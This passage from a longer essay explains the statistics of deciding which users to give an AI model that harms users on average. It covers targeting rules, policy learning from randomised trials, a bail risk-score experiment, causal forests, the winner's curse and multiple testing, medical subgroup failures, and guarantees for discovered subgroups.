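Sensitivity is the share of gainers whom the operator serves under a rule, and specificity is the share of losers whom the operator turns away. In the example, 30 per cent of users gain 4 points and 70 per cent lose 3, so

value = (0.3 × 4 × sensitivity) − (0.7 × 3 × (1 − specificity))

This is positive when

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > 2.1 ÷ 1.2 = 1.75

A targeting rule does more good than harm if a gainer's chance of getting the assistant, divided by a loser's chance, is greater than the total losses divided by the total gains if the operator served everyone. Choosing users at random makes the first ratio 1. If total gains and losses were equal, the second ratio would also be 1, so any rule better than chance would do some good. The more harmful the assistant is on average, the better the rule must be at separating gainers from losers.

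The rule that classifies 70 per cent of each group correctly has a ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33, and passes. At 60 per cent the ratio is 1.5, and the rule fails. A rule that is equally accurate about gainers and losers breaks even at about 64 per cent. Just above that point it achieves very little, and even the 70 per cent rule achieves less than a fifth of what a perfect rule would.

A rule can reach most of the gainers and still do more harm than good. One that reaches 90 per cent of the gainers and 60 per cent of the losers has a ratio of 1.5 and a value of −0.18. A stricter rule that reaches 30 per cent of the gainers and 10 per cent of the losers has a ratio of 3 and a value of +0.15. When the average effect is harmful, an operator with mediocre information should usually serve few people.

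A targeting rule must perform even better when serving users has a cost. If serving each user costs the equivalent of half a point, the 70 per cent rule only breaks even, because the 420 users it selects gain 210 points in total and cost the equivalent of 210 points to serve.

An operator may also believe that harming a user is worse than failing to help one. If a point lost counts twice as much as a point gained, the required ratio doubles to 3.5. A rule that is equally accurate about both kinds of user must then be right about 78 per cent of the time, and the 70 per cent rule has a value of −0.42. A perfect rule keeps its value of +1.2 however heavily harm is weighted, because none of the users it selects are harmed.

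In a real trial nobody can tell which people gained and which lost, so an analyst cannot calculate a rule's sensitivity or double the weight on every individual loss. The rule's value is easier to estimate because it depends only on group averages. Kitagawa and Tetenov describe a form of unequal weighting that works with trial data, in which the analyst transforms the outcome so that a given change counts for more when the person is already badly off. A shopkeeper's last hundred shillings of profit would then count for more than a wholesaler's. The analyst can apply the transformation to each person's observed outcome without knowing what would have happened to that person otherwise.

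### Learning a rule from a trial

An operator who knew the assistant's effect on every group could simply serve the groups it helps. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considers a planner who has only the results of a randomised experiment and wants the highest average welfare. The simplest procedure is to divide people into groups and, in each, choose the treatment with the better average result. If an assistant is harmful on average, this procedure might still serve a few groups, whereas an operator who looked only at the overall result would serve nobody. But choices based on smaller groups are noisier. In a 1999 working paper of the same title, Manski derived conditions on the sample size under which choosing group by group does better than making one choice for everybody.

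Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate the value of a rule directly. Suppose that half the participants in a trial get the assistant. The analyst gives each of those people a score of twice her outcome, and each person in the control group a score of minus twice hers. The scores are doubled because only about half of any group gets the assistant and half doesn't, so the group's mean score estimates the assistant's average effect on that group. To estimate the value of a rule, the analyst adds up the scores of everyone the operator would serve under it and divides by the total number of participants. A computer can repeat this for every rule on a list, such as every possible cut-off on past revenue, and pick the one with the highest estimate.

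Athey and Wager use the same procedure with less noisy scores. To score each person, they predict the outcome with and without the treatment, take the difference, and correct it using the gap between the predicted and observed outcomes. In a randomised trial, this correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and better predictions make the estimate more precise. The method also works without randomisation, under stronger assumptions.

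One advantage of this approach is that the analyst does not need to estimate the effect accurately for every kind of user, which is harder and has its own methods. To choose a revenue cut-off, the analyst only needs to know roughly how the assistant performs above and below each candidate cut-off.

The procedure works only if the list of rules is limited. If too many rules are allowed, a computer could find one that serves exactly those treated participants who happened to do well and those control participants who happened to do badly. Its estimated value would be very high, but it would be useless for anyone outside the trial. Kitagawa and Tetenov cite a result by the economist Jörg Stoye for the case where a characteristic such as income varies continuously and any rule is allowed. The ideal rule could then switch between serving and refusing at ever finer steps of income, so no trial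 is large enough to guarantee coming close to it.

Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore compare the learned rule with the best rule on the list rather than with the ideal one. The learned rule's regret is how far its value falls short of that best rule's. Athey and Wager prove that, in large samples, regret is at most of the order of √(VC/n), where n is the number of participants and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into served and unserved in every possible way. For "serve everyone above some revenue cut-off" it is 1, because no cut-off can select the owner with lower revenue without also selecting the one with higher revenue. A class of rules with four times the VC dimension needs four times as many participants for the same guarantee. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026),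 Athey and Wager allow the class to become more flexible as the trial grows, but more slowly than the square root of the number of participants.

Simple rules also have practical advantages. Athey and Wager mention emergency workers who need a decision tree they can follow in the field, and internet services that need a lookup table because users won't wait. Law or fairness may also rule out using some characteristics. But the best simple rule may perform much worse than the ideal one, and a low regret doesn't indicate how much worse.

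A learned rule with low regret can still harm users. If the best rule on the list adds 0.02 points per person and the regret could be as large as 0.1, users might end up 0.08 points worse off on average than with no assistant. For an assistant that is harmful on average, the list should always include "serve nobody". The best rule then has a value of at least zero, so the learned rule can leave users worse off by at most its regret.

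"Serve nobody" has an estimated value of exactly zero, so when it is among the candidate rules, the highest estimate can never be negative, even if the assistant harms everyone. A positive estimate from the same data used to choose the rule is therefore very weak evidence that anyone benefits.

Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal Subgroup*, studied the gain from treating every group that benefits, compared with treating no one. They found that standard confidence intervals for this gain can also fail when the treatment harms every group. In that case there is nobody to treat, so the true gain is zero. As the sample grows, the estimate and its apparent margin of error both shrink towards zero, and the interval may miss the true gain if the margin shrinks faster. They proposed a modified interval that they expected to be safe in this case, but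 they could not prove it without adding random noise to the estimate. The method is therefore least dependable when an assistant harms every group, which is the case an operator with a harmful assistant most needs to rule out.

### When to show a judge a risk score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, learned a rule of this kind from the courtroom experiment that Imai describes. The experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each arrested person's first hearing there, a judge can either release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail.

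The decision aid was the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It is much simpler than a modern AI model. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. From mid-2017 to 2019, the judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases.

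Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the experiment's final findings. The assessment had some influence on the judge, who agreed with its recommendation in about 75 per cent of cases after seeing it and about 70 per cent without it. When the two disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

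Agreement does not establish accuracy, so the researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who then committed a new crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second kind cannot be observed in any single case, because nobody learns what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because the researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, the share of people who would not commit a new crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If seeing the assessment raises the share of arrestees correctly released by 2 percentage points, the share given unnecessary cash bail must therefore fall by the same amount. This let the researchers estimate the change in the error rate without knowing the error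 rate itself. The method works only if the assessment affects arrestees solely through the judge's decision, so arrestees were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen it.

Showing the judge the assessment did not significantly change the judge's accuracy, overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but the standard error for the overall error rate was 3.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with accuracy improving or worsening by several points.

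This analysis treats both errors as equally bad, but a court might not. The researchers therefore varied the weights when they compared the judge's own decisions with always following the formula. The judge's decisions were clearly better once unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. (The similarity to the 1.75 in the 1,000-user example is a coincidence.) At every lower weight they tried, neither option was clearly better.

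Because the assessment brought no gain on average, the researchers looked for cases in which it might help. They considered only rules that use the two scores and the violence flag, and required that if the judge sees the assessment for one person, the judge also sees it for anyone with equal or higher risk on all three measures. They picked the rule with the lowest estimated error rate, which shows the judge the assessment only when the violence flag is on and both scores are relatively high. The flag was on in 303 of the 1,891 cases, so the judge would see the assessment in at most 16 per cent of them.

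The rule lowered the estimated error rate by 0.01, or about 19 cases in 1,891, compared with never showing the assessment, which is the right comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that this improvement is small. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also reports a test that reversed the consistency requirement, so that the judge could see the assessment in low-risk cases but not in high-risk ones. The best rule of that kind lowered the estimated error rate by 0.0085, almost as much, so the data provide little evidence for choosing between two opposite ideas about when the assessment helps.

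Ben-Michael and colleagues do not report testing the learned rule on new cases. The 0.01 figure comes from the same search that selected the rule. That search could not have produced a negative figure, because it could always have chosen never to show the assessment, which would score zero. Imai's later summary that "only extreme PSA recommendations are useful" is stronger than this evidence supports.

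A test on new cases would have to be large. The researchers calculate that an experiment comparing always showing the assessment with never showing it would have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 2,000 cases, and a 7 per cent chance with 5,000. Randomising only the cases that the rule selects would be far more efficient. If the gain is real and comes from at most 16 per cent of cases, the error rate in those cases must fall by at least 6 percentage points. If those cases also vary about as much as the rest, the researchers' formula implies that just under 5,000 of them would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, but the interim data contained at most 303.

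## Searching trial data for users who gain, and how the search misleads

An analyst who tries every cut-off on past revenue has already guessed that past revenue matters. With many AI assistants, no characteristic is an obvious first guess. The operator may know thirty things about each user but not which of them, or which combination, separates the users who gain from those who lose. A common response is to have a computer use the trial data to estimate the group effect, τ(x), for every combination of characteristics x. The analyst then looks for combinations where the estimate is positive.

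Predicting effects is harder than predicting outcomes. An analyst can check a predicted test score against the real score. But no trial records the effect on any individual, so methods for predicting effects have to work without that check.

### Estimating an effect that nobody observes

One way is to make two predictions and subtract one from the other. The analyst trains one model on the participants who had the assistant and a second on those who did not, then enters the same user's characteristics into both. If the models predict scores of 63 and 60, the estimated effect for users like her is +3. Statisticians call this the T-learner, because it uses two models. Each model makes its own errors, and these can add up when the predictions are subtracted. Suppose the assistant makes no difference to users of a certain kind, but the first model's prediction is 2 points too high for them and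 the second's is 2 points too low. Both would be good predictions of a test score, but subtracting them gives a false effect of 4 points. Imai adds that the method works poorly when one arm of the trial is much smaller than the other.

The S-learner uses a single model, with access to the assistant as one more input alongside age, experience and so on. The analyst predicts each user's score with and without the assistant, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Many errors cancel, but the model has to learn how the assistant's effect depends on all the other inputs, which is difficult. The X-learner goes back to two models, one for each arm, and the analyst uses each to predict what participants in the other arm would have scored had they switched arms. If a participant scored 64 with the assistant and the control group's model predicts 60 for her, her estimated effect is 4. A further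 model then learns to predict these estimated effects from users' characteristics.

The R-learner fits the effect directly, by comparing one set of residuals with another. First, the analyst predicts every participant's score from her characteristics alone, ignoring whether she had the assistant. Call this prediction m(X). What remains of her score, Y − m(X), is how much better or worse she did than expected. Next, the analyst sets T to 1 if she had the assistant and 0 if not, and subtracts the probability of getting it. In a trial that gives the assistant to half the participants, this leaves +½ or −½. The last step is to find the function τ that makes the two sides of this equation agree as closely as possible:

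Y − m(X) ≈ (T − ½) × τ(X)

Suppose that users of some kind average 63 with the assistant and 60 without it. Their expected score, m(X), is 61.5, so those with the assistant average 1.5 above it and those without average 1.5 below. Each difference is half the assistant's effect of 3. The program chooses τ to minimise the squared gaps between users' actual deviations from m(X) and the deviations τ predicts, plus a penalty for complicated versions of τ. The first step has already removed most of the variation in scores that is unrelated to the assistant, so the penalty applies only to the assistant's effect, which is what the operator cares about.

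A causal tree divides users with yes-or-no questions such as "Is she over 40?" The program tries the available questions and keeps, roughly, the one that splits users into the two groups whose effects differ most. It repeats this within each branch, and the final groups are the tree's leaves. The effect in a leaf is the average score of its members who had the assistant minus the average of those who did not. An advantage of the tree is that it supplies the cut-offs. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* that a significant interaction with a continuous characteristic, such as age, may not give doctors a group they can act on.

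The program chose those questions because the effects looked different in the data, so estimating the effects from the same participants would exaggerate the differences. Honest estimation avoids this by building the tree with some participants and estimating the effects in its leaves with the others. A causal forest averages the results of many such trees. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, used honest causal forests to study a tutoring system.

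Honest estimation protects each leaf's estimate only until the analyst uses the estimates to choose among the leaves. If the tree has 20 leaves and the analyst picks the one with the highest estimate, luck in the second set of participants will influence the choice, just as luck in the first set influenced the tree.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics*, doubt that trees need special rules for splitting on effects. They assume the population consists of separate groups, with the same effect for everyone in a group. They prove that, under this assumption, the group with the largest effect is one of these groups, so an ordinary prediction tree that recovers them also finds it. In their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, an ordinary tree identified that group more accurately than the specialised methods.

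Another of their proofs shows why a search for the largest effect tends towards small groups. If the effect varies at all within a group, some part of the group has a higher average effect than the whole, so the search can always find a larger effect by dividing the group again. In trial data, chance alone makes apparent effects vary within every group. Unless the analyst sets a limit, the search will keep dividing until it is choosing among groups of only a few people.

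### Sorting users by baseline risk

Doctors often individualise treatment without estimating separate effects. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, suggests taking the proportional effect from the whole trial and applying it to each patient's risk. A drug that cuts deaths by a quarter lowers a 20 per cent risk of dying by 5 percentage points, and a 2 per cent risk by half a point. Patients at the lower risk may reasonably refuse the drug if it has unpleasant side effects. Doctors can check baseline risk by following untreated patients and counting how many die, but they cannot check an individual effect.

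Sorting users by baseline is much less useful when the average effect is harmful, because a constant proportional effect has the same sign for everybody. If a tutor lowers every student's exam score by 17 per cent, strong students lose more points than weak ones, but no student gains. Sorting by baseline score would then identify only the students who lose the fewest points.

To find a sign reversal, the analyst has to drop the assumption of a constant proportional effect and estimate the effect separately at each level of risk. The comparison of weaker and stronger firms in Kenya is an example. This approach involves far fewer comparisons than a search through thirty characteristics, and the analyst can fix the ranking of users before looking at any effects. But it will miss a reversal that depends on something unrelated to baseline performance.

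The ordering of students should come from a pretest or earlier records. If the analyst instead trains a model of baseline scores on the trial's own control group, and the model fits those participants too closely, it will classify a control participant who had a bad day as a weak student. The "weak" group then mixes unlucky control participants with assistant users of ordinary luck, so the assistant will seem to help weak students. The same regression to the mean made less accurate radiologists appear to gain most from AI.

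### How many participants a search needs

A trial needs four times as many participants to detect a difference in effect between two equal-sized groups of users as to detect an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large. This is because the estimate of the difference is twice as uncertain. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ and half of n participants get the assistant, the standard error is 2σ/√n for the average effect and 4σ/√n for the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

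Take an assistant that costs its users 0.9 points on average, on an outcome with a standard deviation of 10:

| What the trial should detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.9 | 3,900 |
| A difference of 0.9 between two halves | 15,500 |
| A difference of 0.45 between two halves | 62,000 |
| A difference of 0.9 between a tenth of users and the rest | 43,000 |

A sign reversal requires a larger difference between groups, and a larger difference is easier to detect. If the average effect is −0.9 points, one half of the users can gain only if the two halves differ by more than 1.8 points. Suppose one half gains 0.9 and the other loses 2.7. A trial with fewer than 1,000 participants could detect that gap of 3.6 points. But the operator also needs to know whether the first half really gains, and detecting a gain of 0.9 takes 3,900 participants in that half alone, or 7,800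 altogether. A trial of 1,000 could therefore show convincingly that the assistant affects the two halves differently but leave it unclear whether either half should have it. In Kenya, too, the evidence for the gap was stronger than the evidence for the gain.

Because of these numbers, some researchers don't test for differences. *Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects of Reduced Versus Standard Dose of Cabazitaxel*, an analysis of a prostate cancer trial, grouped patients both by predicted risk and by the effect a causal forest predicted. The researchers skipped formal tests because a non-significant result would probably reflect the small numbers rather than equal effects. That is a fair reason not to conclude that everyone responds alike, but skipping the tests leaves readers without a check on whether the apparent differences are real.

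### How the best of twenty groups comes to look good

When there is no effect, a single test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive one time in twenty. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups and the assistant has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real groups overlap (for example, some women are also beginners), which usually lowers the chance somewhat, but it stays far above 5 per cent.

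Choosing the group with the highest estimate causes a second problem, the winner's curse. Suppose the assistant harms everyone in a trial of 2,000 users by exactly 0.9 points. The standard deviation is again 10, and the analyst divides the users into 20 groups of 100, each with 50 users who have the assistant and 50 who don't. Each group's estimate then has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true effect, so the best group appears to gain about 2.8 points on average (−0.9 + 1.87 × 2).

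The more finely the analyst divides the same 2,000 people, the better the best group looks:

| Number of groups | Users in each | Standard error | Average apparent effect in the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 2.0 | +2.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.5 | +10.3 |

Each group's estimate is right on average, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest. In *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies*, Guo, Wei and colleagues (2021) simulated the smallest possible search, with two groups that had the same true effect. They gave one method the list of other variables that mattered, so it estimated both effects without bias. The larger of its two estimates was still too high on average.

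The operator could avoid relying on a single winning group by serving every group that appears to gain. In the trial with 20 groups, six or seven will typically appear to gain. Averaged over the whole population, the estimated value of this rule would be +0.43 points per user, but its true value would be −0.29, because about a third of users would get an assistant that harms all of them.

Ordinary confidence intervals offer some protection, but not enough. A group's 95 per cent interval lies wholly above zero only if its estimate exceeds 3.9 points. In about 15 per cent of such trials, at least one of the 20 groups will exceed that threshold, and the operator will have what looks like statistically significant evidence that the group gains, even though the assistant harms everyone.

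### Counting the errors, and the choices nobody counts

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in a set of tests. The simplest way to hold it at 5 per cent is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 rather than 0.05. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect, and restoring the chance of detecting them to 80 per cent takes nearly twice as many participants.

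A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To hold the rate at 20 per cent with 20 tests, the analyst compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on up to 0.20, then accepts every finding up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold.

The false discovery rate suits an operator who switches thousands of small features on and off and can tolerate a known share of mistakes, but it is a poor fit for someone about to open a harmful assistant to one newly discovered group. It also counts each group equally, regardless of size. If four of five groups really gain but the fifth is by far the largest, most of the people served may still be worse off.

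Neither correction removes the winner's curse. In the trial of 2,000, a group would need an apparent gain of about 6 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, so any group that passed would seem to gain at least that much, however little it truly gained. Some other methods do adjust the estimate or its interval for the search.

All these corrections depend on knowing how many tests the analyst made, and published papers often give no reliable count. An analyst who finds nothing when she divides users at age 60 may try 50, then 45, then a different outcome. If she reports only the comparison that worked, readers will assume it was the only one she made. This can happen without dishonesty, because each change can seem sensible at the time.

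Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, describe how a cutoff changed in a trial of piracetam, a drug meant to protect the brain after a stroke. The researchers had planned to compare patients treated within six hours with those treated later. Piracetam showed no clear benefit overall or within six hours. With a seven-hour cutoff, it seemed to help the patients treated early, though not significantly (p = 0.07). A second trial enrolled only patients within seven hours of a stroke. It stopped early because it had become unlikely to succeed, and its results were never published.

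Readers also seldom see how an analyst chose the algorithm. Imai reanalysed an experiment in which some of 722 disadvantaged American workers got a guaranteed temporary job. He used three machine-learning methods to sort the workers into fifths by how much the programme was likely to raise their later earnings, then tested whether the effect differed between the fifths. The evidence of a difference was very strong with a causal forest (p < 0.001), absent with another tree-based method (p = 0.80), and in between with a third method (p = 0.06). Even the causal forest put the groups in a strange order, as the workers with the second-highest predicted gains appeared to lose about $2,600 a year. An analyst who tried all three methods but published only the causal forest result would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

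Pre-registration limits this freedom. Before seeing the results, the researchers publish a list of the groups, cut-offs, outcomes and methods they will use, so readers can count the tests. But Imai stresses that this does not solve the problem of multiple testing. Publishing a list of twenty tests does not make false positives less likely among them, so the researchers still have to correct for the number of tests. Peto would give somewhat more weight to a single planned comparison if the researchers also predicted which group would do better, but he warns that plans with several subgroup analyses can still produce answers that are wrong in important ways.

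### Medicine's record of subgroup claims

Medical researchers have searched trial data for decades for patients who respond differently to a treatment, and the best-known result is deliberately absurd. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports a test of aspirin in 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack. Within five weeks, 804 of those on aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 1,016 of a similar number on placebo. To show how unreliable subgroups are, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9 per cent (standard error 13) for people born under Gemini or Libra, while it lowered them by 28 per cent (standard error 5) for everyone else.

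The gap between the two astrological groups is about 2.7 standard errors. The p-value would have been below 0.01 if somebody had predicted the gap, but nobody had. Peto explains that the researchers looked at all twelve signs and pooled those with the least promising results. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so finding one striking pair is not surprising.

Two medically meaningful groups, people with diabetes and people with a previous heart attack, also seemed not to benefit. According to the ISIS-2 group, these differences were about as large as the astrological ones and no better supported by other evidence. The researchers argued that the overall result was usually the best guide to the direction of the effect in each group. By the same reasoning, if an assistant is harmful on average, a group that appears to gain from it is probably harmed too. That is a sensible starting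 assumption, but it depends on the researchers' judgement that a drug seldom helps some suitable patients while harming others, which may not hold for software that people use in very different ways.

Other false subgroup findings have affected treatment. A 1978 trial tested aspirin in 585 people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Only 179 of them were women, and the women did not appear to benefit. As *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* recounts, the American drug regulator then approved this use of aspirin only for men, and did not include women until 1998.

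Claims that a treatment's effect differs between subgroups are common, and researchers rarely check them. Wallach and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, found 117 such claims in the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 had support from a test of whether the effects differed. Of those 46, the trials' researchers had planned 13 in advance and adjusted one for multiple testing. Later studies retested only five of the 46 and confirmed none. Five is a small number. Even if 45 per cent of such claims were true, five retests would all fail about one time in twenty.

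Cancer research has a similar record. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 379 large trials that reported results for subgroups. In 55 of them, the trial's researchers claimed that the effect differed between patients, but in 29 of those they had not tested for a difference. Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of 94 of the 101 claims as low or very low.

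The most relevant cases for an operator with a disappointing assistant are drugs that failed overall but seemed to work for one group of patients. Bath and colleagues describe five pairs of stroke trials, including one pair for piracetam, in which the second trial followed up such a group from the first. None of the second trials demonstrated a benefit. Bath and colleagues chose the pairs as illustrations rather than searching systematically, so the pairs do not give a failure rate, but they knew of no case in which following up a group from a single stroke trial had succeeded.

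One of the five was not confirmed in a new trial, despite strong earlier support. In the original trial of glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure, patients treated within six hours of a stroke had about half the odds of a poor outcome. The researchers had planned to compare early and late treatment, and animal experiments, a small pilot trial and a pooled analysis of earlier trials also suggested a benefit. But only 271 of the 4,011 patients were in the early group, and time to treatment was one of 15 characteristics examined. The p-value for the difference was 0.031, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests. When researchers tested the drug in a new trial of 1,149 people in ambulances, the odds of a poor outcome were 1.25 times as high with it as without it (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.60).

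A group's benefit can be real even if a second trial fails to confirm it. In a trial of surgery for bleeding in the brain, patients with bleeding near the surface seemed to benefit, with an odds ratio for a poor outcome of 0.69. A follow-up trial in such patients was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 0.86 (0.62 to 1.20). Bath and colleagues combined the two trials and got 0.78 (0.61 to 1.00), and a more recent trial of a gentler operation also found the benefit concentrated in patients with bleeding near the surface. The effect may well be real but smaller than it first seemed, as expected from the winner's curse.

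Machine learning has not yet clearly improved on this record. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods, including T-learners, S-learners, X-learners and causal forests, on two trials of aspirin for acute stroke. One trial had 19,435 patients in many countries, and the other had 21,106 in China. They trained each method on two-thirds of a trial and tested it on the remaining third, over many random splits. They also trained on one trial and tested on the other.

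To check the predictions, the researchers grouped patients by predicted effect and compared treated with untreated patients in each group. If the predictions were good, patients predicted to benefit would do better with aspirin than without it, and patients predicted to be harmed would do worse. The researchers also matched treated with untreated patients who had similar predicted effects. They then compared these pairs with each other, measuring how often the pair with the larger predicted effect also had the larger difference in outcome.

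None of the 17 methods was consistently reliable, even on patients from the same trial. The failure would have been easy to miss, because most models predicted a similar spread of benefit and harm from aspirin in the training and test patients, and checks of how well they predicted the outcomes themselves looked reassuring. But a model can accurately predict who will do badly after a stroke and still be wrong about whose outcome aspirin would change.

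The methods may have failed because there was little to find, since aspirin prevented death or dependency in only about 13 patients per 1,000. If about half of patients have the outcome, a test set of 6,000 gives a standard error of about 13 per 1,000 for the average effect alone, so even these huge trials could barely test differences between groups. But if aspirin affects everyone similarly, a reliable method should have predicted similar effects for everyone. A doctor who followed these models would have withheld a useful drug from patients the models wrongly marked as harmed.

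### A million students and the value of personal choices

Schmucker and colleagues studied a much larger test in education, using an online tutoring system that CK-12, an American non-profit, runs for school science courses. When a student gets a question wrong, the system shows her one piece of help, such as a hint, a definition or a paragraph from the lesson, and asks her to try again. Human experts wrote all the help, and the software only chooses which piece to show. For several months it chose at random, which gave the researchers an experiment in which about a million students received help more than 23 million times.

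On one biology question about a protein attached to one side of a membrane, 31 per cent of students who received no help got the answer right on their second try. A hint explaining the prefix "mono-" raised that to 69 per cent, and a paragraph from the lesson raised it to 77 per cent. Students given a hint explaining the word "integral" did worse than those with no help, at 26 per cent. The experts who wrote the hints could not reliably predict such differences.

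The researchers first had the system learn which help worked best on average for each question, then show that help to everyone. They compared this with randomly chosen help in 166,000 new practice sessions. In biology, the share of second attempts that were correct rose from 58.5 to 68.3 per cent, and the share of sessions in which students reached their target rose from 67.6 to 71.2 per cent.

They then tested whether choosing help for each student would do better still. It can do so only if the best help differs between students, just as selective deployment is worthwhile only if the assistant's effect changes sign between users. For each of about 7,500 pieces of help, a causal forest used characteristics such as ability, past accuracy and response time to predict which students would do better with it than with the best average choice. Choosing by these predictions was significantly better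 than giving everyone the best average choice for three pieces of help when the outcome was a correct second attempt, for one when it was the student's estimated ability, and for none when it was session completion or a combined score.

For about 10 per cent of the pieces of help, the size of the effect on estimated ability depended on how far into the session the student was. This may only be because help given later has fewer remaining questions to influence, which would not be a reason to give different students different help.

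The million students were spread over thousands of questions. In the membrane example, between 870 and 990 students saw each kind of help. With groups that size, the effect on second attempts would have to differ by about 12 percentage points between high- and low-ability students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Correcting for thousands of tests would raise that threshold further. Smaller reversals could therefore have gone unnoticed. Most of the questions also tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues think effects may vary more where students need deeper understanding.

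The study is still evidence against expecting much from personal targeting. The researchers found large gains from matching help to the question and almost none from matching it to the student. Similarly, whether AI helped or harmed the radiologists' work depended on the case rather than the radiologist. For some questions, none of the available kinds of help was clearly better than giving no help. Schmucker and colleagues concluded that better hints would probably improve the tutoring system more than more elaborate rules about who sees the existing ones.

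## Statistical guarantees for a discovered group

An analyst can correct for multiple tests if she knows how many she ran. A causal forest compares more groups than anyone could list before it produces a ranking, so she doesn't know how many tests to correct for. Statisticians have therefore developed procedures that limit the risk of a false discovery no matter how the analyst finds the group.

### What the analyst can promise

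Let R be the group that the analyst names after studying the trial, and μ(R) its true average effect. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, state the guarantee as

P(μ(R) ≤ 0) ≤ α

The probability of naming a group whose true average effect is zero or negative is at most α, which analysts often set at 5 per cent. The analyst may name no group, which never counts as an error. If serving a user costs the equivalent of half a point, she can replace the zero threshold with 0.5.

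This suits an operator whose assistant is harmful on average, because serving a group that gains on average always beats serving nobody.

Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, note that their version of the guarantee is unconditional. The 5 per cent limit covers all trials, including those in which the analyst names no group, so it is not the chance that a named group is false. Suppose 100 operators each test a harmful assistant. In 90 cases the assistant harms every group, and in the other ten some group gains and the procedure finds it half the time. With α at 5 per cent, the analysts name on average up to 4.5 false groups and five real ones. Nearly half of the named groups could then be false, even though every analyst kept to the guarantee. This share rises as real gains become rarer, and in medicine they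 seem to be rare.

A procedure that never names a group also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee can't be the only criterion for a good procedure. Cheng and colleagues compare procedures by the average value of the group each one finds, counting the value as zero when it finds none.

### Splitting the participants in two

The simplest valid procedure is to divide the participants at random into a discovery set and an evaluation set before anyone looks at the results. The analyst searches the discovery set however she likes, writes down one group, and tests that group on the evaluation set. Because the evaluation data did not influence her choice, an ordinary test is valid and there is no winner's curse.

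Splitting the data between search and test leaves fewer participants for the test. In the earlier example, a sign-up questionnaire picks out a quarter of users, who gain 2.6 points on average. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 and the trial has 2,000 participants. If the analyst had known the group in advance, she could have tested all 500 of its members and had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the gain with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. After an even split, only 250 members remain for the test, and the chance falls to 66 per cent. Even this lower figure assumes that the search found exactly the right group in the other half.

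She could put 80 per cent of participants in the evaluation data, which raises the same group's chance of passing to 83 per cent, but leaves her only 400 people to search. If she then finds an equally large group with half the gain, the chance of passing drops to 37 per cent.

The result also depends on which users fall in which half. An analyst who dislikes the result can split the data again, but if she reports only the split that worked, the guarantee no longer holds. Averaging over many splits removes this temptation, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, the average doesn't correspond to the effect in any one group.

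With only one test to spend, the analyst has to decide what kind of group to look for in the discovery data. Here are three candidates from a single ranking of users, each tested on 1,000 people:

| Group served | Average effect in the group | Value of the rule | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | +5.0 | +0.25 | 55% |
| Top 25% | +2.6 | +0.65 | 66% |
| Top 50% | +1.5 | +0.75 | 51% |

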